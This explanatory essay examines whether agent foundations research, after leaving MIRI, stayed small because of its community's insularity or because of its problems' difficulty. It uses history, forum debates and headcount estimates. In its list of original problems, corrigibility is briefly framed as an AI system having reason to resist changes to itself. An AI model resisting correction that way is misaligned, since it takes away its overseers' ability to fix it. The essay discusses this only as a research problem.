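# Agent foundations research outside MIRI since 2020: did the community's culture or the problems themselves limit its growth?

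## What is agent foundations research, and how did it leave MIRI?

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and what it would take for a powerful one to be aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues goals that are good for people. An agent here is any person, animal or machine that forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to reach goals. The research began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and drew few researchers from outside. Between 2020 and 2024, MIRI wound down the work while other people and programmes continued it. People disagree about why the field stayed so small. Some attribute it to the insularity of the community around MIRI, and others to the problems themselves.

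### Two senses of the term

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe (MIRI, *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*). MIRI made agent foundations its main research focus in 2013 and wrote an agenda for it at the end of 2014.

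*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argued for that agenda partly from the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe reasoned that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described chess as a tree of possible moves to search. Nobody can build the whole tree, but a programmer who understands the idea knows what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of understanding of general intelligence before anyone built machines whose mistakes could kill people.

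MIRI's researchers picked problems that looked tractable, that were specific to alignment, that people could not safely leave to an AI, and that few others were studying. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial, because many people already worked on it. Since they chose problems partly because few people studied them, the field would have started small regardless of its culture or the difficulty of its problems. Its size in 2014 is therefore poor evidence for either explanation.

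According to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI put "agent foundations" in the title of its 2014 agenda only in July 2016, to distinguish it from a second agenda it was starting. In the narrow sense, the term means work on the problems in the 2014 agenda and on the closely related list that MIRI researchers later grouped as "embedded agency". "Agency foundations" might have been a better name, because the aim was to understand what reasoning, planning and self-modelling consist of, and MIRI did not want the first powerful AI systems to be agents in every sense of the word.

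In the broad sense, agent foundations covers any formal or conceptual work on the foundations of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment, whatever field its methods come from. One reply to *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations*, a question on LessWrong, proposed starting from models of viruses and cells, and treated the body's defences against cancer as an example of controlling subagents. This approach has little to do with the logic and decision theory that MIRI favoured, but it counts as agent foundations in the broad sense. Any claim about growth depends on which sense is meant, because the broad field can gain many people even if nobody new works on the original problems.

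LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning and AI that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, and the Alignment Forum is its sister site for alignment research. Agent foundations researchers publish much of their work on these two sites, and *Some Summaries of Agent Foundations Work*, an attempt at a survey, draws on both.

### The original problems

Most theories of rational action place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, as its foil. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations, weights each by 2 to the power of minus the program's length, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so its hypotheses can never include AIXI itself. Robots and people, however, are part of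 the world they act on. The narrow problems are mostly difficulties that arise when theorists stop assuming that the agent is outside its world.

- Decision theory: how an agent should compare its options when its own choice is one more fact about the world, and when the world may also contain copies of the agent or accurate predictors of it.
- Logical uncertainty: how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that no one has yet proved. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, gave a partial answer, an algorithm whose probabilities behave like market prices that no efficient trader with limited appetite for risk can exploit for unlimited profit.
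- Embedded agency: the general problem of describing agents that have no sharp border with their environment, are smaller than it, reason about themselves, and consist of parts that may work against each other.
- Self-trust, or "tiling": how an agent can rely on a later or more capable version of itself without predicting exactly what that version will do. An agent that trusts its successor because it trusts the output of its own reasoning falls into inconsistency. One that trusts without any reason can put off a task forever, confident that its later self will see to it.
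- Corrigibility: how to get an AI system to accept changes to itself, or even help with them, when its goals give it a reason to resist.

An agent has trouble predicting a world that contains it. For example, Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone trying to map a road still under construction, whose builders will see the map and build so as to disprove it. If there are only two possible routes, the builders will choose the one the map doesn't show. Knowing more about the builders would not help the mapmaker, because publishing the map changes where they build.

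Randomness can solve this problem. Suppose the mapmaker publishes a probability *p* that the road will go left, and the builders take whichever route the map rates less likely. If *p* is above one half, the road goes right, and if it is below, the road goes left, so the forecast favours the wrong route in both cases. At exactly one half, neither route is less likely, and if the builders toss a coin, the forecast is correct. Benya Fallenstein of MIRI, with Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, built a general theory on this idea in 2015. Their "reflective oracle" is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. It answers at random wherever a definite answer would make itself false. They proved that such oracles exist, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still builds on the result. However, agents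 that use these oracles are unrealistic because they need unlimited processing power.

Choosing raises a further difficulty, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with the "five-and-ten problem". An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about the money. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". The agent takes the five if it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, and otherwise takes the ten.

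Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If a proof of P existed, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the ten, and logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. A proof of P would therefore make P true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, anyone who can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true can also prove the statement itself. So P does have a proof, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the five dollars instead of the ten.

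People take the ten without difficulty, but attempts to write down a formal reasoner that does the same kept running into trouble of this kind. Demski and Garrabrant treat the case as a symptom of that trouble, and nobody at MIRI was worried that a real machine would pass up the ten. Demski and Garrabrant also tried an obvious repair, making the agent occasionally act at random so that it learns what its other option brings. This works in many cases, but it teaches the agent what happens when it acts unpredictably, and the same act may have different results when it is a settled habit that others can foresee.

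### The push of 2017 and the statement of 2020

In 2017 MIRI's leaders moved their main effort to a new programme of building software to test ideas about alignment, which Soares (2018) described in *2018 Update*. Its boldest aim was a new basis for optimisation, transparent by design, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections by which neural networks learn. MIRI kept the details private. One reason Soares, who then ran MIRI, gave for the move was that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could now contribute, whereas MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". The newer work also let MIRI relax its demand for an extremely close fit in "research taste". That demand is consistent with either explanation for the field's limited growth, since it may reflect a closed community or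 a subject with few outside standards of progress.

Soares wrote that the agent foundations problems remained a major focus alongside the new programme. That distinction matters for reading MIRI's next announcement, *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020. In it, Soares reported that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the domain or flaws in the underlying theory. Slow progress was part of the trouble, because he thought the field had to finish its work before human-level AI arrived and that work moving too slowly to do so was better dropped.

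That project was the private one begun in 2017. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) likewise announced a cut only to the directions described in the 2018 post. MIRI named two pieces of agent foundations research as its most interesting public work of the year. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" are a way of describing agents without taking the border between agent and world as given. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" is a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside all of one's hypotheses.

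Some readers confused the two programmes. The person who posted *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations* initially believed that MIRI had given up its main approach to understanding agency, then added a note that distinguished the broad sense of "agent foundations" from the narrow one and pointed to a MIRI employee's comment that the narrow work was continuing. MIRI never used "largely failed" to describe its work on the original problems, so the phrase is weak evidence that they are intractable.

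### From reduced support to departure

Still, agent foundations did not become MIRI's top priority again. By its own later account, MIRI gave "smaller-scale support" to both programmes in 2021 and 2022 while its leaders looked for better plans. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. For those two years at least, this explains the team's lack of growth without reference to the community's culture, and the difficulty of the problems mattered only because it made MIRI's leaders lose hope.

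The larger change came in January 2024, when the institute announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave two reasons. First, MIRI had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. Most of MIRI's researchers had estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive in a poll in autumn 2023, and the median answer was nine years. Second, the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings about extinction than MIRI had foreseen, so an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development looked slightly less hopeless. Soares and Yudkowsky went further than some colleagues and held that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of cognitive ability, but should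 first find ways to enhance human minds.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was the institute's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and suggested using its agent foundations experience to develop theoretical frameworks that could support regulation.

The team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had grown steadily more pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results soon enough, given how fast AI was advancing. They could have reached that conclusion whether they thought the problems would take thirty years of steady effort or could never be solved, so we can't tell from the decision which they believed.

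MIRI (2024) projected reserves of $16 million in its end-of-year update, enough for just over two years, so a lack of money did not force the split either. Senior staff had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would raise its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal umbrella. They decided against both, and Garrabrant and the others continued as independent researchers.

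## What does the insularity explanation claim, and what would count against it?

After June 2024, MIRI no longer employed the people who had built agent foundations, and newcomers had to enter the field through another group or alone. This change, along with the programmes that others had been starting since 2020, should have let more people in if the old community had been keeping them out, but should have made little difference if the problems were the obstacle. People use "insular" and "hard" for several different complaints, though, so both explanations need to be broken into more specific claims before anyone can test them against the record.

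### The case against the community

The insularity explanation is that the field stayed small because of how its founding community behaved. It combines three claims.

- Recruitment: new researchers came through one social network, so people outside it never met the problems or could not find a way in.
- Publication: the work appeared on a forum instead of in journals, so it earned its authors no credit anywhere else.
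- Deference: the founders decided which problems counted and whose work was good, so people with other ideas stayed away.

*Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, a LessWrong post from early 2022, makes the recruitment complaint from the viewpoint of someone trying to get in. According to the post, a student who wanted to do safety research with machine learning could take a master's degree and a PhD, often on a scholarship, and could fall back on a well-paid industry job if the research went badly. Someone drawn to MIRI's problems had no such path. MIRI no longer seemed to be running internships or its workshops for computer scientists, it was publishing less for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, and few other employers had any use for knowledge of its problems. The most likely way in was to save enough to live on for 3 to 12 months and try to produce something impressive.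 The author found this odd, because AI safety had plenty of funding and MIRI had skipped its yearly fundraiser.

The same post also criticizes publishing on forums instead of in journals. A paper that passes peer review gives its author some standing with people outside the field. A forum post doesn't, and its upvotes partly measure popularity and ease of reading. It also draws less criticism from experts than journal review would.

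These habits extend well beyond agent foundations. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, describes a research community whose members share funders, offices and friends. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, were too busy, and did not want to. Alex Altair, an independent researcher in agent foundations, told Transformer that choosing people for a new team was much easier when they were already acquaintances, because a stranger from the internet needed vetting.

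But according to the same essay, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. The community's insular habits did not stop safety research as a whole from attracting people, so they can't explain on their own why agent foundations attracted so few.

The deference claim is more specific to MIRI. A strong supporter of agent foundations, commenting on *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, thought MIRI had "a rather insular view of itself", though partly with good reason, since it had done most of the interesting research. The commenter had urged MIRI staff to set up something like a PhD apprenticeship, but met little interest. The commenter also pointed out that academics were already working on related mathematics, sometimes under other names, such as "Chu spaces" for Garrabrant's Cartesian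 frames.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) contains much that critics of deference could quote. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that brilliant people hired from other fields could not tell good alignment work from bad, and that their funders couldn't either unless he evaluated everything himself, which he did not have the stamina to do. He also wrote that reading his list of dangers could not make someone a core researcher, because that took the ability to write the list unprompted, which apparently nobody else had done. A newcomer who believed this would conclude that only Yudkowsky's approval was worth having. But he based his view on the nature of the subject, arguing that most celebrated scientists proved themselves in fields where results soon show who is right, and that they may do worse in fields where results do not. He did concede that very talented people, especially in their twenties, had better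 odds than a random recruit if they were interested and had done the reading.

### The case against the problems

Yudkowsky's reason belongs to the problem explanation, which is that the field would have stayed small whoever had founded it. One version is that the problems are too difficult, or that nobody has posed them well enough to solve. The other is that researchers get no feedback on whether they are on the right track, and cannot divide the work into pieces they can publish. A problem can have either defect without the other. Fermat's last theorem was extremely hard, but everyone agreed on what would count as a proof, and mathematicians published partial results for centuries.

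The first reply to *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* accepted nearly all of the post's facts but reversed the causation. The replier called the research "preparadigmatic", meaning that its researchers have not agreed on which concepts to use, which skills to teach or how to judge results. On this view, the field has no standard course because nobody knows what it should teach. It has no equivalent of peer review because most of the researchers think most of the others are taking the wrong approach, so any credibility a review gave would probably be fake. The awkward route into the field is even useful, because people who can find their own way in may also be able to find their own way in research.

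The post's author answered that the route also selects for people who have savings or happen to live near San Francisco, and neither has much to do with that talent. Philosophy also lacks a settled paradigm, and its teachers handle this by introducing students to a wide range of views. This is a good objection, because philosophy still has departments, journals and a steady supply of students, so disagreement about method can't by itself keep a subject tiny.

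The replier's best evidence was that MIRI had tried internships and workshops, which had produced few new theorists. This counts against the idea that MIRI only needed to give outsiders a way in. It is weaker evidence about people those programs never reached.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) used two imaginary new researchers to describe how a lack of visible progress could lead people to leave a field one by one. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI system to report what it really knows. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to policy work. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other and gets small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Alice leaves the hard problem even though nobody in the story has bad motives or defers to anyone. The story is hypothetical,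 but it can be checked against real careers. If it describes them well, people should be leaving the hard problems soon after they come to understand them.

Wentworth also blamed recruitment, but for a different reason. He thought student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, had been sending the field ordinary science undergraduates, when the core problems needed roughly the ability of a physicist with a doctorate. He said physicists who understood the problems tended to see a way to start on them. He proposed recruiting such people and having them form a community mostly separate from the existing one, which would do little to cure insularity. A critic who later reviewed the post replied that choosing tractable problems is often correct, that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants, and that most of the post was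 a complaint about other researchers' taste. If Wentworth is right about physicists, the difficulty of the problems depends partly on who works on them, so recruitment and difficulty are not fully separate causes.

### Altair's essay and its critics

In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Alex Altair defends the field but accepts much of the complaint about feedback. Scientists look for a theory that fits what they observe and test it on new observations, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Altair wants to understand agents, which exist in the world, by almost purely mathematical means, without yet being sure which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair thinks this makes the research harder and is one reason many people don't "get" it.

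People often ask agent foundations researchers what experiments they plan. Altair compares this to asking why they haven't soldered a prototype. Powerful agents do not exist yet, they would be too dangerous to build for an experiment, and present AI models do not show the phenomenon in question. Altair also does not think that researchers lack data. They know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work, but they do not understand what follows from it. The model here is the theory of computation, much of which people worked out before they had computers. Altair supposes that Alan Turing did not get past any obstacle in his 1936 paper by running an experiment.

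Altair had described Turing as trying to understand computation in order to build better computers. Commenters pointed out that Turing wrote that paper to settle a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and that computers came later. Altair was not confident of the original account and welcomed the correction. The correction weakens the analogy because Altair, unlike Turing, does not yet have a precise question to answer and is still looking for the right objects to ask about.

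The longest criticism came from a reader who does not work on AI safety. This critic argued that mathematicians can write down endless elegant structures, most of which will never apply to anything, and that people overrate elegance as a guide to truth because they remember the few that did. In the critic's view, only observation can pick out the right structure. Researchers can observe humans, who are generally intelligent and act somewhat like agents, and today's AI models, which are easy to experiment on. The critic saw little reason to expect a theory of agency with no implications for either to fit the first dangerous AI system. The critic also suspected that computation is unusual in having such a tidy theory.

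Another reader defended armchair theorizing, noting that Einstein's account of simultaneity, several of Galileo's concepts and Turing machines all began in thought experiments or mathematics. Most experiments fail too, the reader argued, so a high failure rate alone is not enough reason to reject the method. The critic answered that such theories succeeded because scientists tested them and threw out the ones that failed.

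Altair then narrowed the original claim, explaining that "experiments" had meant things like running neural-network code, not all contact with reality. Altair worries constantly about whether assumptions match the world, and intends to look for concrete applications once there is a theory that makes strong claims. "But I don't even have one yet", Altair wrote after a little over three years of work, adding that it might take a few more.

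Another commenter compared the field to string theory, whose subject matter is beyond the reach of experiments, and asked for any prediction about present or near-future systems. Altair said that such predictions were the aim. Someone else had used the theory of ideal prediction that also underlies AIXI to predict that language models would approximate an ideal predictor reasonably well without extra training. A test apparently supported this prediction, though the person who made it called the connection loose.

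The critic seems to me too quick to treat mathematics without experiments as doomed, but the timetable matters more than the method for the field's growth.

Neither side disputes that a capable researcher can work for more than three years without having a theory to test. A PhD student, or anyone living on a one-year grant, needs something to show much sooner. Pure mathematicians face similar delays, but they can get credit along the way by publishing partial theorems in journals. The lack of feedback therefore does the most harm where the publishing system is weakest.

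### Too few hours to judge?

In 2023 Matt MacDermott discussed how to strengthen agent foundations, in the broad sense, with Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who later helped to organise the ILIAD conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment. MacDermott thought that a useful theory of agency might well be within reach, mainly because so few person-hours had gone into looking for one. There was not yet much evidence that it couldn't be done. He wanted many people with different expertise to try, hoping that a small fraction would find something fundamental.

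MacDermott is right that a lack of results after little effort proves little, but the lack of effort itself needs explaining. If people like Wentworth's Alice try the problems and give up within months, total person-hours will stay low because of the problems. The total therefore can't show whether the culture or the problems kept effort low, but a record of how many people tried and how long they stayed might.

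MacDermott proposed a "reverse MATS", in which a junior who knew the alignment literature would assist an experienced scientist in, say, complexity science or information theory, rather than train under a senior alignment researcher. The two would look for a connection between their fields, and the junior could warn of well-known traps, such as assuming that a system's goal will match the signal its developers trained it on. MacDermott expected that approaching scientists cold would be difficult, because he knew of no introduction to the subject that looked legitimate enough for an academic to use to justify a project. This supports the publication claim, since ordinary journal articles would have supplied such an introduction.

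Ammann liked the direction but put less weight on juniors as guides and more on workshops, conferences and personal networks, which could help experts see how their knowledge applied. She had also seen people get absorbed in puzzles about agency that had little to do with AI risk.

Gietelink Oldenziel argued that ideas win academics over and money does not. They have spent years honing particular skills, so they will take up a problem if they think it tractable, interesting and open to attack by the methods they already have. He looked for three things in a recruit:

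- a real concern with alignment, as opposed to using the word as a label for an existing hobbyhorse;
- a belief that alignment is a deep technical problem that needs theory as well as experiments;
- an acceptance that large language models and deep learning matter, which he found surprisingly rare in some university AI departments.

These criteria are sensible, but they select for opinions as well as ability, and people most often acquire that combination of opinions in the alignment community. A programme could advertise in every physics department and still admit mainly people who already thought like its organisers. Academics who choose problems to suit their methods may also draw the field away from its original problems.

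### What each explanation predicts

An observation helps to decide between two explanations only if one of them made it more likely than the other did. In the language of probability:

odds after the observation = odds before it × (its probability if insularity was the main limit ÷ its probability if the problems were)

Suppose someone gives the two explanations even odds, and thinks most recruits would abandon the original problems with probability 0.8 if the problems were the main limit and 0.4 if insularity was. If most recruits do leave, the odds should move to two to one in favour of the problem explanation. Suppose this person also gives growth in total headcount a probability of 0.6 under insularity and 0.5 under the problem explanation. Seeing growth would then move even odds only to six to five in favour of insularity. These numbers are invented, but anyone who cites the field's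 growth or stagnation as proof is assuming some such pair of probabilities.

The table gives rough expectations for five observations. "Separation" means independence from MIRI in staff, money, venue, forum and choice of problems. "Uptake" means work on an agent foundations problem by researchers the founding community did not recruit.

| Observation | If insularity was the main limit | If the problems were the main limit |
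|---|---|---|
| Headcount after separation | Rises as new recruiters and venues open | Stays flat, or rises and then falls as entrants give up |
| Share of recruits from other fields | Rises once someone recruits there | Stays low, or rises mainly among people who bring their own problems |
| Whether recruits stay on the narrow problems | Many stay, since getting in was the obstacle | Most move to work with experiments or quicker theorems |
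| Uptake by people without ties | Grows once outsiders can read the problems in their own journals and vocabulary | Stays rare even among outsiders who know the problems well |
| Differences in growth between topics inside one community | Small, since the topics share recruiters, forums and habits | Large, with faster growth where feedback is better |

Headcount is the weakest of these tests, because a rise could come entirely from the broad field and a fall could come from lost funding. The share of recruits from other fields mostly reflects where a programme advertised. It becomes informative when combined with what the recruits did afterwards, because the problem explanation does not easily explain why someone from biology would still be working on self-trust three years after arriving.

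Comparing topics within one community is more revealing, because much of the culture is the same across them. The supporter who called MIRI insular described a session at an effective altruism conference with about twelve tables, each for a different AI safety topic. Nearly all were full, but the agent foundations table had two people. One session is weak evidence, but everyone there had come through similar channels, so those channels can't explain why they chose different tables.

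Deference can explain why one topic declines while others in the same community thrive, since followers may abandon a line of work if respected founders say it will not succeed in time. Large differences between topics therefore count much more against the recruitment and publication claims than against the deference claim. Uptake by outsiders matters because separating deference from difficulty would require people who knew the problems well but did not care what the founders thought.

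Both explanations can also be true, and each may reinforce the other. Without shared standards, organisers fall back on people they know, as Altair did when choosing a team. A closed group then has little reason to restate its problems so that strangers can work on them. Which to change first depends on which is the cause. If the lack of shared standards causes the insularity, more open recruitment will bring in people who soon leave. If insularity keeps the problems badly posed, outsiders may be able to fix them.

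### Why this is not a clean experiment

Economists have run a much better test of whether leading figures keep others out of a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. They defined each scientist's subfields by the wording and subject keywords of papers, not by friendships or citations, and compared them with similar subfields whose stars had lived. After a death, the star's collaborators published much less in the subfield, while the number of papers by people who had never collaborated with the star rose by 8.6% on average. The newcomers' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

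The prospect of challenging the stars appears to have been enough to deter outsiders, as the stars did not seem to block rivals through their control of money or journals. Where a star's close collaborators formed a tight network, or could limit access to funding or publication, fewer outsiders entered the field even after the star died. So deference can limit entry without anyone intending it, and may continue to do so after a founder leaves.

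Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 scientists, but agent foundations offers only one institute, and no matched field whose founders stayed. The effect would be hard to see even with a matched field, because in a field that produced fifty papers a year, a rise of 8.6% would be about four papers. They also warned against applying their results to fields with very different patterns of collaboration, such as pure mathematics, whose tiny teams are rare in the life sciences. Agent foundations resembles pure mathematics in this respect.

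The founders' reason for leaving creates a worse difficulty. A scientist's death usually has nothing to do with a subfield's prospects, but Soares and Yudkowsky withdrew their support because they had lost hope of results in time. They said so publicly, so the departure that was supposed to remove their influence also exerted it. If the field then failed to grow, the problems might have been too slow to yield, as they believed, or their pessimism might have put people off.

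The separation was also incomplete. Garrabrant and his colleagues kept working after they left, and newer programmes took teachers from the old circle. For example, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the logical induction paper, mentored in the 2022 summer fellowship of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. Such a programme can widen recruitment without changing which problems people work on, so its results are relevant to the recruitment claim but hardly relevant to deference.

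Participants in these programmes were also a selected group. Applicants were already curious about alignment, and organisers picked the ones they expected to do well. If participants stayed in the field, that may have had more to do with them than with the problems. Their departures are somewhat better evidence about the problems, since people chosen for their interest and ability should be the least likely to give up. But funding, language models and shrinking estimates of the time left before powerful AI were also changing people's plans in the same years.

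## How many people work on agent foundations now, and has the number grown?

Probably between ten and twenty people work full-time on agent foundations, if the term covers only research close to MIRI's original programme. Under a broader definition, the number is in the thirties or forties. Nobody has taken a census, and the published figures are mostly outsiders' estimates based on websites and papers. Under either definition, agent foundations has become a smaller part of AI safety research since 2020, but it is much harder to tell whether the number of people working on it rose or fell.

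### A count by organisation

The most detailed source is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It lists 70 organisations that do or once did technical AI safety research, and gives each a founding year, a single category and a size in full-time equivalents (FTEs). McAleese guessed each size intuitively after looking at the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work.

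Four of the organisations are in the agent foundations category. MIRI is listed with 10 FTEs and a closing date of 2024. The others are Vanessa Kosoy's group CORAL (2), Alex Altair's Dovetail (5), and Orthogonal (1), which works on giving an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics. The category therefore had 18 FTEs before MIRI's team left and 8 afterwards. McAleese counted 604 FTEs at all the organisations still active in 2025, so those 8 made up about 1.3% of technical AI safety. (McAleese first published a total of 620, which included a duplicate, but the percentage is the same.) The technical field as a whole had been growing by about 21% a year.

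### Who else belongs in the count?

Because each organisation has only one category, research on the foundations of agency also turns up under other headings. Five more organisations fit the broad sense fairly well:

- Timaeus (8 FTEs) studies how structure forms in neural networks during training. It uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models where many parameter settings give the same behaviour.
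- Simplex (2) applies computational mechanics, a theory from physics of the internal states a system needs in order to predict a process optimally.
- The Alignment Research Center, or ARC (4), tries to formalise explanations of what a neural network is doing, so that people can predict which new inputs will make it misbehave.
- The Alignment of Complex Systems group, or ACS (5), builds formal models of agents that consist of smaller agents.
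- PIBBSS (5) recruits from other sciences. Its figure probably covers the people who run its programmes better than the fellows who pass through them.

Adding these 24 FTEs to the 8 gives 32, or 5.3% of the field. McAleese classed Timaeus and Simplex as interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute. If they are excluded for that reason, the total is 22.

Three other cases are doubtful. Vincent Conitzer's group (8 people) works on game theory for AI, the company Softmax (3) works on alignment among many agents, and Steven Byrnes (1) studies how the brain produces social instincts and hopes to adapt some of them for AI. If all three are included, the total is 44.

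McAleese's categories fit the original problems only loosely, as Conitzer's group shows. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), one of a series of annual surveys, lists among the group's output a set of test questions about "Newcomb-like" problems, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice in advance. These problems belong to decision theory in MIRI's original sense, but the group is outside the agent foundations category and is as large as everything now in that category combined.

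McAleese assumed that each organisation stayed the same size from its founding to its closure, so the total for a given year is the sum of the sizes of the organisations that existed then. The table gives this total for three years.

| Who counts | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 | Share of field, 2020 | Share of field, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations category | 12 | 18 | 8 | 7.8% | 1.3% |
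| Same category without MIRI | 2 | 8 | 8 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Category plus the five organisations | 12 | 40 | 32 | 7.8% | 5.3% |
| Plus the three doubtful cases | 12 | 49 | 44 | 7.8% | 7.3% |
| All technical AI safety | 154 | 522 | 604 | 100% | 100% |

Agent foundations either shrank by a third or nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, depending on the definition. Its share of the field fell under every definition that includes MIRI, though only slightly under the widest one.

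The second row is the most relevant to the dispute about culture and difficulty. Agent foundations outside MIRI grew from 2 FTEs to 8, while the rest of technical AI safety grew from 142 to 596, so both roughly quadrupled. The whole increase in agent foundations came from two small groups, Dovetail and Orthogonal, which opened in 2022 and 2023. If their founders had chosen other work, the category would not have grown. Its growth is therefore only weak evidence against the view that the problems put off nearly everyone who looks at them, and two decisions are too few to support an explanation of the whole field.

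### How far to trust the sizes

The assumption of constant size makes the estimates for earlier years unreliable. It gives MIRI 10 FTEs of agent foundations research in 2000, when its founders were trying to speed up AI. A reader who was around in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI that year, against about 50 in McAleese's model. McAleese agreed that the model was too high and blamed this assumption. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese's earlier count from 2022, instead assumed that every organisation grew steadily from nothing, which is wrong for organisations that hire quickly and then level off.

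For a category this small, the assumption also means that the count can change only when an organisation opens or closes, so the 8 FTEs outside MIRI in both 2023 and 2025 don't show that staffing stayed flat. Altair, who is well placed to know, put Dovetail at an average of 2 FTEs in 2024, while McAleese has 5. If 5 is right for 2025, Dovetail more than doubled in about a year and the table doesn't show it. Using Altair's figure would also lower the total before MIRI's team left from 18 to 15.

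The published count may also be too low. Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions to past years always went up. The 2022 count had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but the 2025 count has more than 100 for that year. The reader suspected that McAleese keeps finding people who had already been working for years, and calculated that the true current figure might be 50 to 100% higher than the published one. McAleese replied that the new list covers more organisations, which supports the suspicion, but also that the change of model had raised the early figures by itself. If the reader is right and the error is the same for agent foundations, the 8 FTEs would be 12 to 16.

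### What the annual reviews add

The *Shallow reviews* sort technical AI safety work by research agenda instead of by employer, so they can include people who work alone. Gavin, who gives only a first name, compiled the first one with collaborators in 2023, and the latest is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). The reviewers call their work shallow because they are not specialists in most of the agendas. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025.

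| Entry (estimated FTEs) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Natural abstractions (Wentworth and others) | 2? | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | no entry | no entry | 1–10 |
| Corrigibility | 3 | 1–10 | two entries, 1–10 each |
| Dovetail | no entry | 2 | part of "agent foundations", no estimate |
| Developmental interpretability | 10 (Timaeus) | 10+? (Timaeus) | 10–50 |
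| Representation geometry | no entry | 1–10 (Simplex) | 10–50 |

The learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to develop a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AI systems people would want. Natural abstractions is the hypothesis that many different minds will form similar concepts of the world. Neither was on MIRI's original list, but both are closer to it than the last two entries, which concern the internal workings of neural networks.

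The first five entries add up to 7 FTEs in 2023, between 7 and 25 in 2024, and between 7 and 43 in 2025. These figures are compatible with anything from no growth to sixfold growth over the period. An estimate for the entry called "agent foundations" would help most, but the 2025 review doesn't give one.

The 2024 reviewers first gave Dovetail a range of 1 to 10, which Altair corrected to 2. Arb Research names only Abram Demski for tiling, or self-trust, and only Jeremy Gillen for one of the two corrigibility entries. So the low end of each range is more plausible than the high end. If each of the four ranges in 2025 stands for about 2 FTEs, the total is 11, or 16 with Dovetail's 5. This rough total is close to the corrected version of McAleese's count, and the estimate of ten to twenty is based on both.

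The reviews also name some of the people working on each agenda. The first five entries, together with the "agent foundations" entry of 2025, name 5 different people in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Much of that increase comes from better searching, since the reviews grew from about 200 links to about 800 over the same period. Some of it comes from MIRI's own staff, because the 2023 review had no entry for MIRI's team. Demski, for example, was working there at the time but is counted as new when he appears later. Counting names also overstates the amount of work, since the 2024 review names five people at Dovetail for the equivalent of two full-time jobs.

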